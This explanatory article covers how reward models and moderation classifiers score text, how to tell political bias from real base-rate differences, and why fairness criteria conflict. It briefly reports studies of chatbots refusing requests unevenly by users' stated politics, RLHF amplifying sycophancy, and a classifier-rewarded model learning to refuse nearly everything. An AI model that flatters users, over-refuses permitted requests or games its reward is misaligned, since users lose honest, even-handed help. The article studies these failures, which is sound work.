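# When a safety model's scores track political identity: how to tell bias from signal

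## How safety models score text, and what a political correlation can mean

Reward models and moderation classifiers are machine-learning models that give text a numerical score. A reward model scores the quality of a chatbot's responses, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot toward higher-scoring answers. A moderation classifier scores text for a kind of harm, such as hate or threats, and flags the text when the score passes a set level. Some platforms also use credibility scores, which rate how reliable a claim or news source is. When researchers compare any of these scores across political groups, the averages often differ. The gap may come from a slant in the model or from real differences in what the groups write, and researchers can't tell which from the averages alone.

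### How a reward model gets its scores

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, describe a reward model as a language model with a linear head: a last layer that puts out a single number where an ordinary language model would put out the next word. To train it, developers show people a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. The dataset that Revel and colleagues studied, from the AI company Anthropic, holds 160,800 such pairs. Training then rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

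P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. The sigmoid turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a penalty, which for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response is a point ahead and 1.31 when it is a point behind. The fit is never perfect, and the reward model that Revel and colleagues tested gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of pairs.

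The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change any predicted choice, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measurement. In a political audit, the gap between two answers to the same question has a definite meaning, but comparing answers to different questions may partly reflect an offset that training did not determine.

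The formula also assumes that it doesn't matter who chooses, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that often fail in practice. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the left-leaning of two answers only because they lean left themselves, and the other 40 prefer the right-leaning one only because they lean right. The best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in favor of the left-leaning answer, and a difference in quality could produce the same gap.

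### Why a small slant matters

A gap of 0.41, or even a much smaller one, matters because developers use the scores to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the mathematical ideal, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score/penalty).

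*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through an example of what this does to a small error. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points toward one kind of response. The overall preference then moves from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score gap is about 0.12. Training multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12/penalty), which is 1.13 when the penalty strength is 1 and 3.3 when it is 0.1. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the paper is about stressed raters rather than partisan ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any slant in one direction.

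Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates with high reward among the responses the starting model already gives. Strictly, the correlation is with an exponential of the reward, so a few very high scores can dominate. The size of the shift also depends on how divided the starting model is. If it takes one side 99% of the time, training has little room to shift it.

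They tested the idea on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several responses per prompt and kept the top-scoring one. Drawing more responses increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and reduced it on the others. The experiment measured only agreement, but the theorem covers any measurable trait of a response, including political lean.

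The training also helps only up to a point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimized against an imitation of it. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Past the peak, further optimization mostly exploits the imitation's errors, which could include a political slant.

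Moderation classifiers can also supply the reward in training. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a small chatbot with a reward of 1 when their classifier judged its output safe and 0 otherwise. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%, and an independent classifier still rated 98.1% of responses safe. The chatbot could therefore give safe responses without refusing nearly every prompt, but refusing was the easiest way to satisfy the classifier. If a classifier were too quick to flag one party's topics, this kind of training would presumably teach a chatbot to refuse those topics.

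### From score to flag

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free moderation service, shows what a classifier's output looks like. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. In the example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for "violence" and 0.38 for "graphic violence", and only "violence" is flagged.

The cut-off between the two is a policy choice. *FlexGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier that scores text from 0 to 100, suggests flagging at 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A post that scores 45 would therefore be flagged on a platform with moderate enforcement but allowed on one with loose enforcement. The training data also affects which posts are flagged. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made their classifier more likely to label borderline cases safe.

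Six terms recur in disputes over such flags. The numbers in the table come from an invented batch of 1,000 posts. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 posts that break the rule and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of a group's posts that really break the rule | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Threshold | The score at which a post gets a flag | Whatever cut-off produced these flags |
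| False positive rate | The share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| False negative rate | The share of violating posts that the classifier misses | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Precision | The share of flagged posts that really break the rule | 80 of 125, or 64% |
| Calibration | Posts with the same score turn out to be violations equally often in every group | If 70% of one party's posts at a score of 0.7 are violations, so are 70% of the other's |

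These quantities are easy to confuse. In the example, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, but 36% of its flags are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, an otherwise careful survey, defines the false positive rate as the share of flags that are wrong.

The term "calibration" also needs care, because engineers often use it without reference to groups. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the model's scores as calibrated to the likelihood that content matches a category. Scores can be calibrated overall without being calibrated for each party. For example, posts scoring 0.7 might be violations 80% of the time in one party and 60% in the other.

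Operators mostly worry about blocking harmless text, so they set thresholds to keep the false positive rate low. This can make a classifier miss much more harmful text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one type of classifier, held to a false positive rate of 1%, kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of language models as moderators, a model with few false alarms passed an exclusionary statement that contained no slur, while two other models caught it. A political audit that reports only wrongful flags therefore overlooks some possible unfairness, since a group can also suffer from abuse that the classifier misses.

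### Whose political identity

"The scores track political identity" can refer to four different people or things, and each has its own evidence.

- The author's party: in *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of election talk on X, Republican posts scored as more toxic than Democratic ones.
- The user's party: in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), ChatGPT refused 76% of conservative-leaning requests from users who had introduced themselves as liberal, and 44% from self-described conservatives.
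- The group spoken about: in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), one language model playing left-leaning characters found hate in 65% of items aimed at Democrats and 56% of those aimed at Republicans; with right-leaning characters the figures were 49% and 68%.
- The lean of the text itself: in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026), right-leaning posts were more often toxic than left-leaning ones on most campaign issues.

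Mixing these up can reverse a conclusion. The X study also looked at replies, and there Democratic posts drew the more toxic ones. Someone who asks which party's authors score worse and someone who asks which party's authors receive more abuse will get opposite answers from the same data. (The party labels in that study came from a classifier of its own, which was right about 77% of the time when it called a post Democratic and 83% when it called one Republican.)

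ChatGPT refused more often when a request clashed with the user's stated politics, so its result is not a tilt toward one party either. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones, the reverse of the pattern for conservative-leaning requests. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found something closer to a one-way tilt in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which refused conservative-coded users 34.6% of the time, 1.6 times the rate for liberal-coded ones, whatever the topic. Race made an even larger difference than ideology in that model. Both studies counted a chatbot's refusals, which are only indirect evidence of how a reward model or classifier scores text.

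When a text is about a political group, its scores depend first on the written policy. OpenAI defines hate by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. Party is not on the list, so attacking people for being Republicans or Democrats counts as harassment, and an audit of the "hate" score alone would miss it. To measure the effect of a text's own political lean, researchers give reward models matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning claims on one topic. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used this method and found higher scores for the left-leaning claims.

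### What could produce the gap

The simplest explanation is that the groups behave differently. If 4% of one group's posts break a harassment rule and 2% of the other's do, a perfect classifier will flag the first group's posts twice as often. The election studies are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because a biased classifier would produce the same averages.

Slanted labels are the main rival explanation for a political correlation. Preference labels are judgments that people make under instructions, in a culture and often in a hurry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that they are not ground truth in the way that answers in a mathematics dataset are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer relying on references from earlier bosses who saw a woman's missed days as unreliability but overlooked a man's. A model that learns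 from those references will reproduce the bias, and will look accurate to anyone who checks it against similar references. Collecting more labels does not help because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show, averaging cancels random errors but not shared ones.

A reward model's slant can come from the language model it was built on, not only from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value differences between reward models to their base models, chiefly the Llama and Gemma families. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and held the source and quantity of preference data fixed.

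A model may also rely on a feature that merely correlates with party. Revel and colleagues call such unintended influences "spoiler features" and estimated their effects by regressing scores on features of the text. When they rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model often disagreed more with human choices. Designers can counter this problem with paired examples, as the Qwen team did when it matched "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that its classifier would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. In politics the feature might be a slogan, a dialect or a web address, and such a feature may explain the warnings that ChatGPT showed on links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform. Removing one such feature may not be enough, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that correcting a single bias can cause the model to learn to rely on another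 feature that correlates with it.

The most serious charge against a safety model is that it uses identity directly, giving otherwise identical text a different score when only the name of the group changes. OpenAI acknowledges in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its classifier may have this flaw for "certain demographic attributes". To address it, OpenAI built template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the slot with a real group to make a hateful example and with a random object to make a safe one. It reports that this reduced the bias "to some degree". *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a related problem in reward models that score computer-generated pictures, where race and gender predicted the scores in ways that image quality could not fully explain.

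Last, the sample may be skewed. If the training data contain few ordinary posts from one group, the model has little chance to learn what that group's harmless speech looks like. Even equal numbers may not be enough. The Stanford entry describes face-recognition systems that did worse on women partly because the training photographs showed celebrities, who wear more makeup than other women. An auditor's sample can be skewed too. If a researcher collects posts that users have reported, the results will reflect users' reporting habits as well as the classifier's behavior.

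These explanations can all be true at once. A party's supporters could break a rule somewhat more often, raters could exaggerate the difference, and the model could then learn from their ratings to treat a slogan as a sign of rule-breaking. Evidence for one explanation doesn't show how much of the gap the others account for.

Accuracy also doesn't settle whether a classifier is fair. Suppose one party's supporters did break a rule more often, and a classifier added points for the author's party. It might become slightly more accurate on average, but it would also raise the score of every supporter who had done nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about when such generalizations are acceptable, but the Stanford entry points out that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk, as when airports screen everyone's bags. Leaving party out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem,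 because other features can stand in for it. On one account in the entry, a feature is a proxy for a protected trait if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with that trait. By that test, a spam filter could legitimately treat a web address that fraudsters use as a warning sign, but a campaign slogan would be a proxy if it predicted violations only because it correlates with the party of the people who repeat it.

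## What base rates explain, and why no score passes every fairness test

If one group breaks a rule more often than another, even a perfect classifier will flag that group's posts more often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts from group A break the rule, compared with 100 of 1,000 from group B. To equalize the flag rates, the classifier would have to miss violations from A or flag harmless posts from B. Unequal flag rates alone therefore don't prove bias. Hedden (2021) notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers widely reject equal flag rates as a test of fairness because even an omniscient algorithm would fail it.

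We can check whether a difference in base rates explains the size of a gap in flag rates, as well as its direction. The share of a group's posts that a classifier flags is the base rate × (1 − false negative rate) / precision. If precision and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, the flag rates have the same ratio as the base rates, so twice the violation rate produces twice the flag rate. If one group's flag rate is three times the other's, either its violation rate is also three times as high, or the classifier's precision or false negative rate differs between the groups.

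A real difference in base rates doesn't show that the classifier is fair, either. Here are three classifiers that could run on the same 2,000 posts.

| Classifier | Group | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | A | 200 | 160 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| | B | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Careless with A | A | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
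| | B | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Equal error rates | A | 200 | 160 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| | B | 125 | 80 | 64% | 20% | 5% |

The careless classifier flags exactly as many posts in each group as break the rule, so an auditor who compared only those totals would find nothing wrong. But half of its flags in group A are on harmless posts, and half of A's violations stay up. The base rates do differ, but the classifier is also much worse for A.

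### Why equal precision gives unequal false alarms

Even the equal-precision classifier is more than twice as likely to flag a harmless post from A as one from B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this disparity follows from arithmetic.

In a group of N posts with base rate p, pN posts break the rule, and the classifier catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, so at 80% precision there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p)N harmless posts gives the false positive rate, FPR:

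FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, or 5%. For group B it is 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.022, or 2.2%. Only the first factor, the odds that a post breaks the rule, differs between the groups.

If the base rates differ and precision is equal, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal. The one exception is a classifier that never flags a harmless post, which has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, however many violations it misses. Otherwise, an operator who wants equal false positive rates has to give up equal precision or equal false negative rates. The third classifier in the table equalizes false positive rates by flagging 25 more harmless posts from B. It catches no more violations and leaves A's results unchanged, but raises the share of wrong flags on B posts to 36%. Keeping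 precision at 80% and cutting A's false positive rate to B's 2.2% would mean catching only about 71 of A's 200 violations, while still catching 80 of B's 100.

The group with the higher base rate tends to have the higher false positive rate. Some accounts wrongly say it always does. Suppose A has the higher base rate, but the classifier can't tell its posts apart and scores them all at 0.2. In B, it scores 100 posts at 0.6 and the rest near 0.04. These scores can be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing in A and flags about 40 harmless posts in B.

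Chouldechova points out that even well-calibrated scores can have unequal precision between groups at a given threshold, because the groups' posts may be spread differently above it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Some US judges use it when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica studied COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and called the tool biased against Black defendants. Long (2020) gives the figures in *Fairness in machine learning*. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had scores ProPublica counted as high risk. Among those with a new arrest, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had scores it counted as low risk.

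Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Both sides' figures were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. With base rates that far apart and precision roughly equal, the two groups had to have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

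The false positive rates didn't have to differ by as much as they did, however. The counts in the two papers imply that about 63% of the Black defendants scored as high-risk had a new arrest, compared with 59% of the white ones. The odds of a new arrest were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, so with equal precision and equal false negative rates, their false positive rate would also have been 1.6 times as high, but it was 1.9 times as high. Most of the rest comes from the false negative rate. COMPAS put 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest in the high-risk group, but only 52% of the white ones. A single cut-off on a calibrated score can produce this remainder when more of one group's scores lie above the cut-off, so it isn't necessarily bias. But it is a reason to calculate how much of a gap base rates explain before attributing the whole gap to them.

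The conflict was known before 2016. Long quotes the psychologists Hunter and Schmidt, who wrote about test bias in 1976 that the two definitions "almost invariably conflict".

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Unless the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly, a score cannot meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated within each group, harmless cases have the same average score in both groups, and violating cases have the same average score in both groups.

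The proof is short, and the numbers above are enough to follow it. Calibration means that among posts scoring 0.3, 30% are violations, so the scores of those posts add up to the number of violations among them. The same holds at every score, and therefore for the group as a whole: A's scores add up to 200 and B's to 100. Now let x be the average score of a harmless post and y the average score of a violating one. If x and y are the same in both groups, then:

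- Group A: 800x + 200y = 200
- Group B: 900x + 100y = 100

Dividing by 200 and by 100 gives 4x + y = 1 and 9x + y = 1. Both can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model predicts perfectly, giving every harmless post a 0 and every violation a 1. If the two base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

Equal base rates only make it possible to meet the three conditions. Giving every post the same score, the shared base rate, meets them but is useless for moderation. A better score may or may not meet them.

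Suppose a realistic, calibrated classifier gives violating posts an average score of 0.6 in both groups. By the same equations, harmless posts must average 0.10 in group A and 0.044 in group B. A's harmless posts therefore score more than twice as high on average, and improving the classifier can't remove the difference entirely unless it becomes perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

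The proof holds however the scores are produced, whether or not the classifier can see the author's party, and it also applies to human moderators. But it assumes the labels are correct. If the labels exaggerate one party's violations, the base rates in the equations are wrong too.

The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition called Spanning to avoid the conflict. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

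### Why a longer checklist doesn't help

These theorems concern particular combinations of tests, but Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of tests can certify that a classifier is fair.

One proof defines a fairness test as a comparison of two averages. The test averages some function of a post, such as whether the classifier flags it, over each group, and the classifier passes if the averages are equal. The proof represents the entire difference between the two groups' data as a vector, δ, and each test as a direction, v. The classifier passes a test when the dot product of v and δ is zero, which means the two are at right angles. A list of m tests covers at most m of the infinitely many directions in the space. If the groups' data differ at all, the classifier can pass every test on the list only if δ is at right angles to all of them. But δ is then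 the direction of another test, which the classifier fails. Unlike the earlier theorems, this result holds even when the base rates are equal.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because it counts any difference between the groups as a failed test, and supporters of two parties will inevitably write differently. If one side mentions the border more often, a test that compares mentions of the border will fail, but few people would call that unfair. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a limited family of tests can be checked completely. They also show that the remaining difference shrinks as an auditor adds well-chosen tests. On COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after two tests, although the researchers computed these from the data rather than using familiar tests such as equal false positive rates. In a political audit, a list of passed tests shows only that the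 classifier passed those tests.

Smola and Smola also examine the popular remedy of stripping group information from the data before it reaches the model. In moderation, that would mean turning each post into features that carry no information about the author's party. They claim broadly in their abstract that such features lose all predictive signal, but their theorem applies only when base rates differ and the features have the same distribution in both groups overall, among harmless posts, and among violating posts.

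The reason is again arithmetic. If harmless posts have feature distribution H in both groups, and violating posts have feature distribution V in both, then group A's posts as a whole are 80% H and 20% V, and group B's are 90% H and 10% V. These two mixtures can be identical only if H and V are identical, in which case no classifier could tell violating posts from harmless ones. Features that meet only some of these conditions can still be useful.

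The paper also puts a price on partial success. For a classifier that gives yes-or-no flags, define the signal as the share of violations it catches minus the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. Then:

signal ≤ (gap in flag rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

The classifier with equal error rates catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, so its signal is 75 percentage points. The base rates are 10 points apart, so the two gaps in the numerator must add up to at least 7.5 points. Because the error rates are equal, all 7.5 points appear in the flag rates, which are 20% and 12.5%. A developer can move the difference between groups from one measure to another, but can't remove it without making the classifier less useful.

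### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Kleinberg and colleagues do not take a side on which condition to give up, but Long does. He argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, using an example about grading.

A teacher has two discussion sections of 30 students. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, 80% of the Bs she gives are correct. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 in Section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. So 10% of the students who deserved an A got a B in Section 1, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, one of the 4 students wrongly given a B in Section 2, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the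 teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that if the inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain of unfairness because of it.

The argument is persuasive if the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade in either section, but the figures don't establish that she would have. They fit a teacher who doesn't know which section a paper comes from, if the A papers in Section 2 happened to be harder to recognize. They fit equally well with a teacher who reads Section 2 more harshly. Her As are also less reliable in Section 2, where 6 of the 10 she gives are deserved, compared with 18 of the 20 in Section 1. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to give her the same paper under both section numbers. Kilbertus (2021) makes the general point in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*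 that two causal structures can generate identical data and still call for different conclusions about fairness. A table of scores, labels and parties can't show how the classifier would have scored the same post from the other side.

Long also argues that to equalize false positive rates, an operator has to apply different thresholds to the two groups, and so treat two people with the same estimated risk differently. Long imagines a government that uses COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black applicants, so some of them would be denied money that equally risky white applicants received.

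Hedden reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In his example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It is hard to imagine a fairer algorithm. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. Ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and precision is 75% in A and 60% in B. The algorithm meets only one of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists, which is calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though he allows that failing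 one may still be some evidence of unfairness.

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. Similarly, if one party's supporters write in plain insults and the other's in sarcasm, a fair classifier will make more mistakes about the sarcastic posts even when the base rates are the same. But while a coin's label gives the best possible prediction of its flip, a better reader might understand the sarcasm. If the posts look ambiguous only because the classifier was trained on few like them, the higher error rate is a defect the developer could fix. *People are not coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden, argues that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

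### The case for and against calibration

Hedden's example doesn't count against calibration, and Long considers calibration necessary for fairness in ordinary cases. He imagines a score of 8 that means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black ones. A judge who detains everyone at 8 or above then accepts a 20% chance of error for a white defendant at that score and a 40% chance for a Black one. The effect is the same as openly setting a lower bar for detaining Black defendants. The equivalent in moderation would be a platform that removes both parties' posts at a score of 0.8, even though that score means a lower chance of a violation for one party's posts than for the other's.

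Calibration alone guarantees little, though. A classifier could ignore what posts say and give every post from A a score of 0.2 and every post from B a score of 0.1. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.15 would remove everything A wrote and nothing B wrote. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare this kind of scoring to redlining, the illegal practice of judging loan applicants by their neighborhood. If majority and minority applicants within each neighborhood default at similar rates, a bank that scores by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, has calibrated scores and can use them to turn away creditworthy people in riskier areas. They add that an inexperienced designer can cause the same problem by leaving out information that would distinguish individuals.

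They also argue that calibration sometimes requires a model to use group membership. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a gender-blind score overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for this reason. Political group membership could matter in the same way when the same language is a threat in one political community and a running joke in another. Few platforms would want to defend a classifier that used party as an input, but a classifier without it might be miscalibrated for both parties. When calibration conflicts with blindness to group membership, Hedden is inclined to give up blindness.

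In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects to the claim, often made by defenders of calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu points out that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose posts that score 0.7 are violations 70% of the time for both parties, but within one party the figure is 90% for posts about sports and 50% for posts about religion. The meaning of the score on a religious conservative's post then depends on whether a moderator groups it with other conservatives' posts or with other religious speech. Checking more groups doesn't solve this. Only a perfect classifier is calibrated within every group, because for any other classifier one can define a group that contains only the cases it gets wrong. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu argues that it affects every attempt to get from group statistics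 to fairness for an individual. An auditor who checks calibration by party has therefore assumed that party is the group that matters, which is reasonable in a dispute about political bias but still needs to be justified.

Others doubt that fairness always requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

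Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score, and they give an example on each side. In the first, Ann and Bob get film recommendations, each with a score that is supposed to be their chance of liking the film. They watch whenever the score is above 0.5. Watching a good film is worth +1, watching a bad one −1, and not watching 0. Ann's scores are calibrated and Bob's are not, so Bob watches bad films and skips good ones. If the scores are miscalibrated for men in general, men are worse off, and Loi and Heitz count that as discrimination. Equal error rates wouldn't prevent this, because mistakenly watching a film Bob had a 10% chance of liking is worse for him on average than mistakenly watching one he had a 40% chance of liking.

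In the second example, a judge uses high-risk and low-risk labels to decide on parole, and the only harm counted is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If this happens to equal shares of the men and women who would not have reoffended, neither group is worse off, even though the labels are not equally reliable for both. Loi and Heitz note that equal error rates no longer guarantee equal harm if one averages over all defendants rather than only those who would not have reoffended.

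### Removals, warning labels and training rewards

If the right test depends on use, the same moderation score may need different tests in different parts of a platform. The costs of the two kinds of mistake are the place to start. Long gives a formula for the threshold at which acting on a score becomes worthwhile. If correct decisions cost nothing, it reduces to:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

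A platform that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation should remove posts that score above 0.8. If a misplaced warning label is as bad as a missing one, the threshold for labels is 0.5. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an operator should usually build the most accurate score possible and then apply one such threshold to everyone. Long agrees unless mistakes hurt one group more than another. He does not think a difference in base rates is a reason for different thresholds.

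Removing a post resembles the judge's decision because a mistake mainly harms someone who wrote a harmless post and has no say in the matter. The false positive rate measures the share of each party's harmless posts that are removed, so Loi and Heitz's reasoning gives some support for equalizing it. But their judge could ignore the harm from people wrongly released, while a platform has to consider the people a missed threat reaches. In the worked example, moving from equal precision to equal false positive rates means removing 25 more harmless posts from B, and it would be hard to explain to the people who wrote them why that was fairer.

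Long concedes that a high false positive rate can harm a community as a whole, beyond the harm to each person, and this seems more relevant to politics. If a platform removes 5% of one side's harmless posts and 2% of the other's in the week before an election, the removals may skew the debate, even if each one was reasonable by itself. That would be a reason to give wrongful removals more weight, either for everyone or for the side that loses more of its harmless posts.

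A warning label is closer to the film recommendation. Readers see it and decide what to believe or share, so they need it to be equally reliable on both parties' posts. Under the classifier with equal error rates, a label is right 80% of the time on A's posts and 64% of the time on B's. Readers who learned to trust the labels from A's posts would be too suspicious of labeled posts from B. Equal precision therefore seems the better test for labels, or calibration if the platform displays the score itself. A label can also damage an author's reputation, but the author has less at stake than when the post is removed.

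A training reward works differently from both, since nobody loses a post or reads the score. The score changes what the chatbot will later write for everyone, so the harm of a slant doesn't fall on whoever wrote the responses that scored badly. It also isn't obvious how the cost formula would apply, because training has no threshold for action. With a threshold of 0.5, posts scoring 0.30 and 0.35 are treated the same, but in training even a gap that small makes a difference.

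### Scores without a threshold

The theorems apply only partly to reward models. Chouldechova's equation requires a threshold and a true yes-or-no label, and a reward model has neither. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues requires scores that are probabilities. A raw reward is not a probability, so it makes no sense to ask whether responses that score 7 are good 70% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two rewards into a probability, so the theorem applies here too. Suppose raters compare a refusal with an answer for many prompts, and prefer the refusal for 20% of prompts about party A and 10% of prompts about party B. Each pair corresponds to a post, and a preference for the refusal corresponds to a violation. If the model's probabilities are calibrated for both kinds of prompt, the average probability it gives to a refusal must differ between the parties, either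 among the pairs where raters preferred the refusal, among the pairs where they preferred the answer, or both. The only exception is a model that predicts every choice perfectly, and real reward models are far from that.

Whether the fairness tests conflict depends on what the auditor counts as the outcome. If the two responses appear in random order and the auditor asks only whether the first one wins, the base rate is 50% for any group of prompts. The theorem's exception for equal base rates then applies, so the tests don't conflict.

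The most common political comparison pairs a left-leaning answer with a right-leaning answer to the same prompt. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because every pair contains one answer of each kind, so there are no two groups of pairs to compare. The base-rate argument still applies. If raters prefer the left-leaning answer in 60% of pairs because it really is better in those pairs, an accurate reward model will favor left-leaning answers on average, and that gap is no more proof of bias than unequal flags are. But a real difference in quality doesn't rule out bias either, because the model may exaggerate the difference or may have learned to reward a party's vocabulary instead of the quality that went with it.

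Smola and Smola's result about removing group information comes closest to covering raw rewards, because it needs neither a threshold nor probabilities. Treat the reward as a single feature, and suppose that each response is either acceptable or not, and that left-leaning responses in some dataset are acceptable more often than right-leaning ones. If a developer adjusted the rewards until their distribution was the same for both sides overall, among acceptable responses, and among unacceptable ones, the theorem implies that the adjusted reward would carry no information about which responses are acceptable, so training on it would be pointless.

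An auditor can get around the problem by pairing each left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one of equal merit. The base rates are then equal by construction and can't explain a gap in the rewards. The hard part is finding pairs that are equal in merit.

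## Reward models tested on matched political statements

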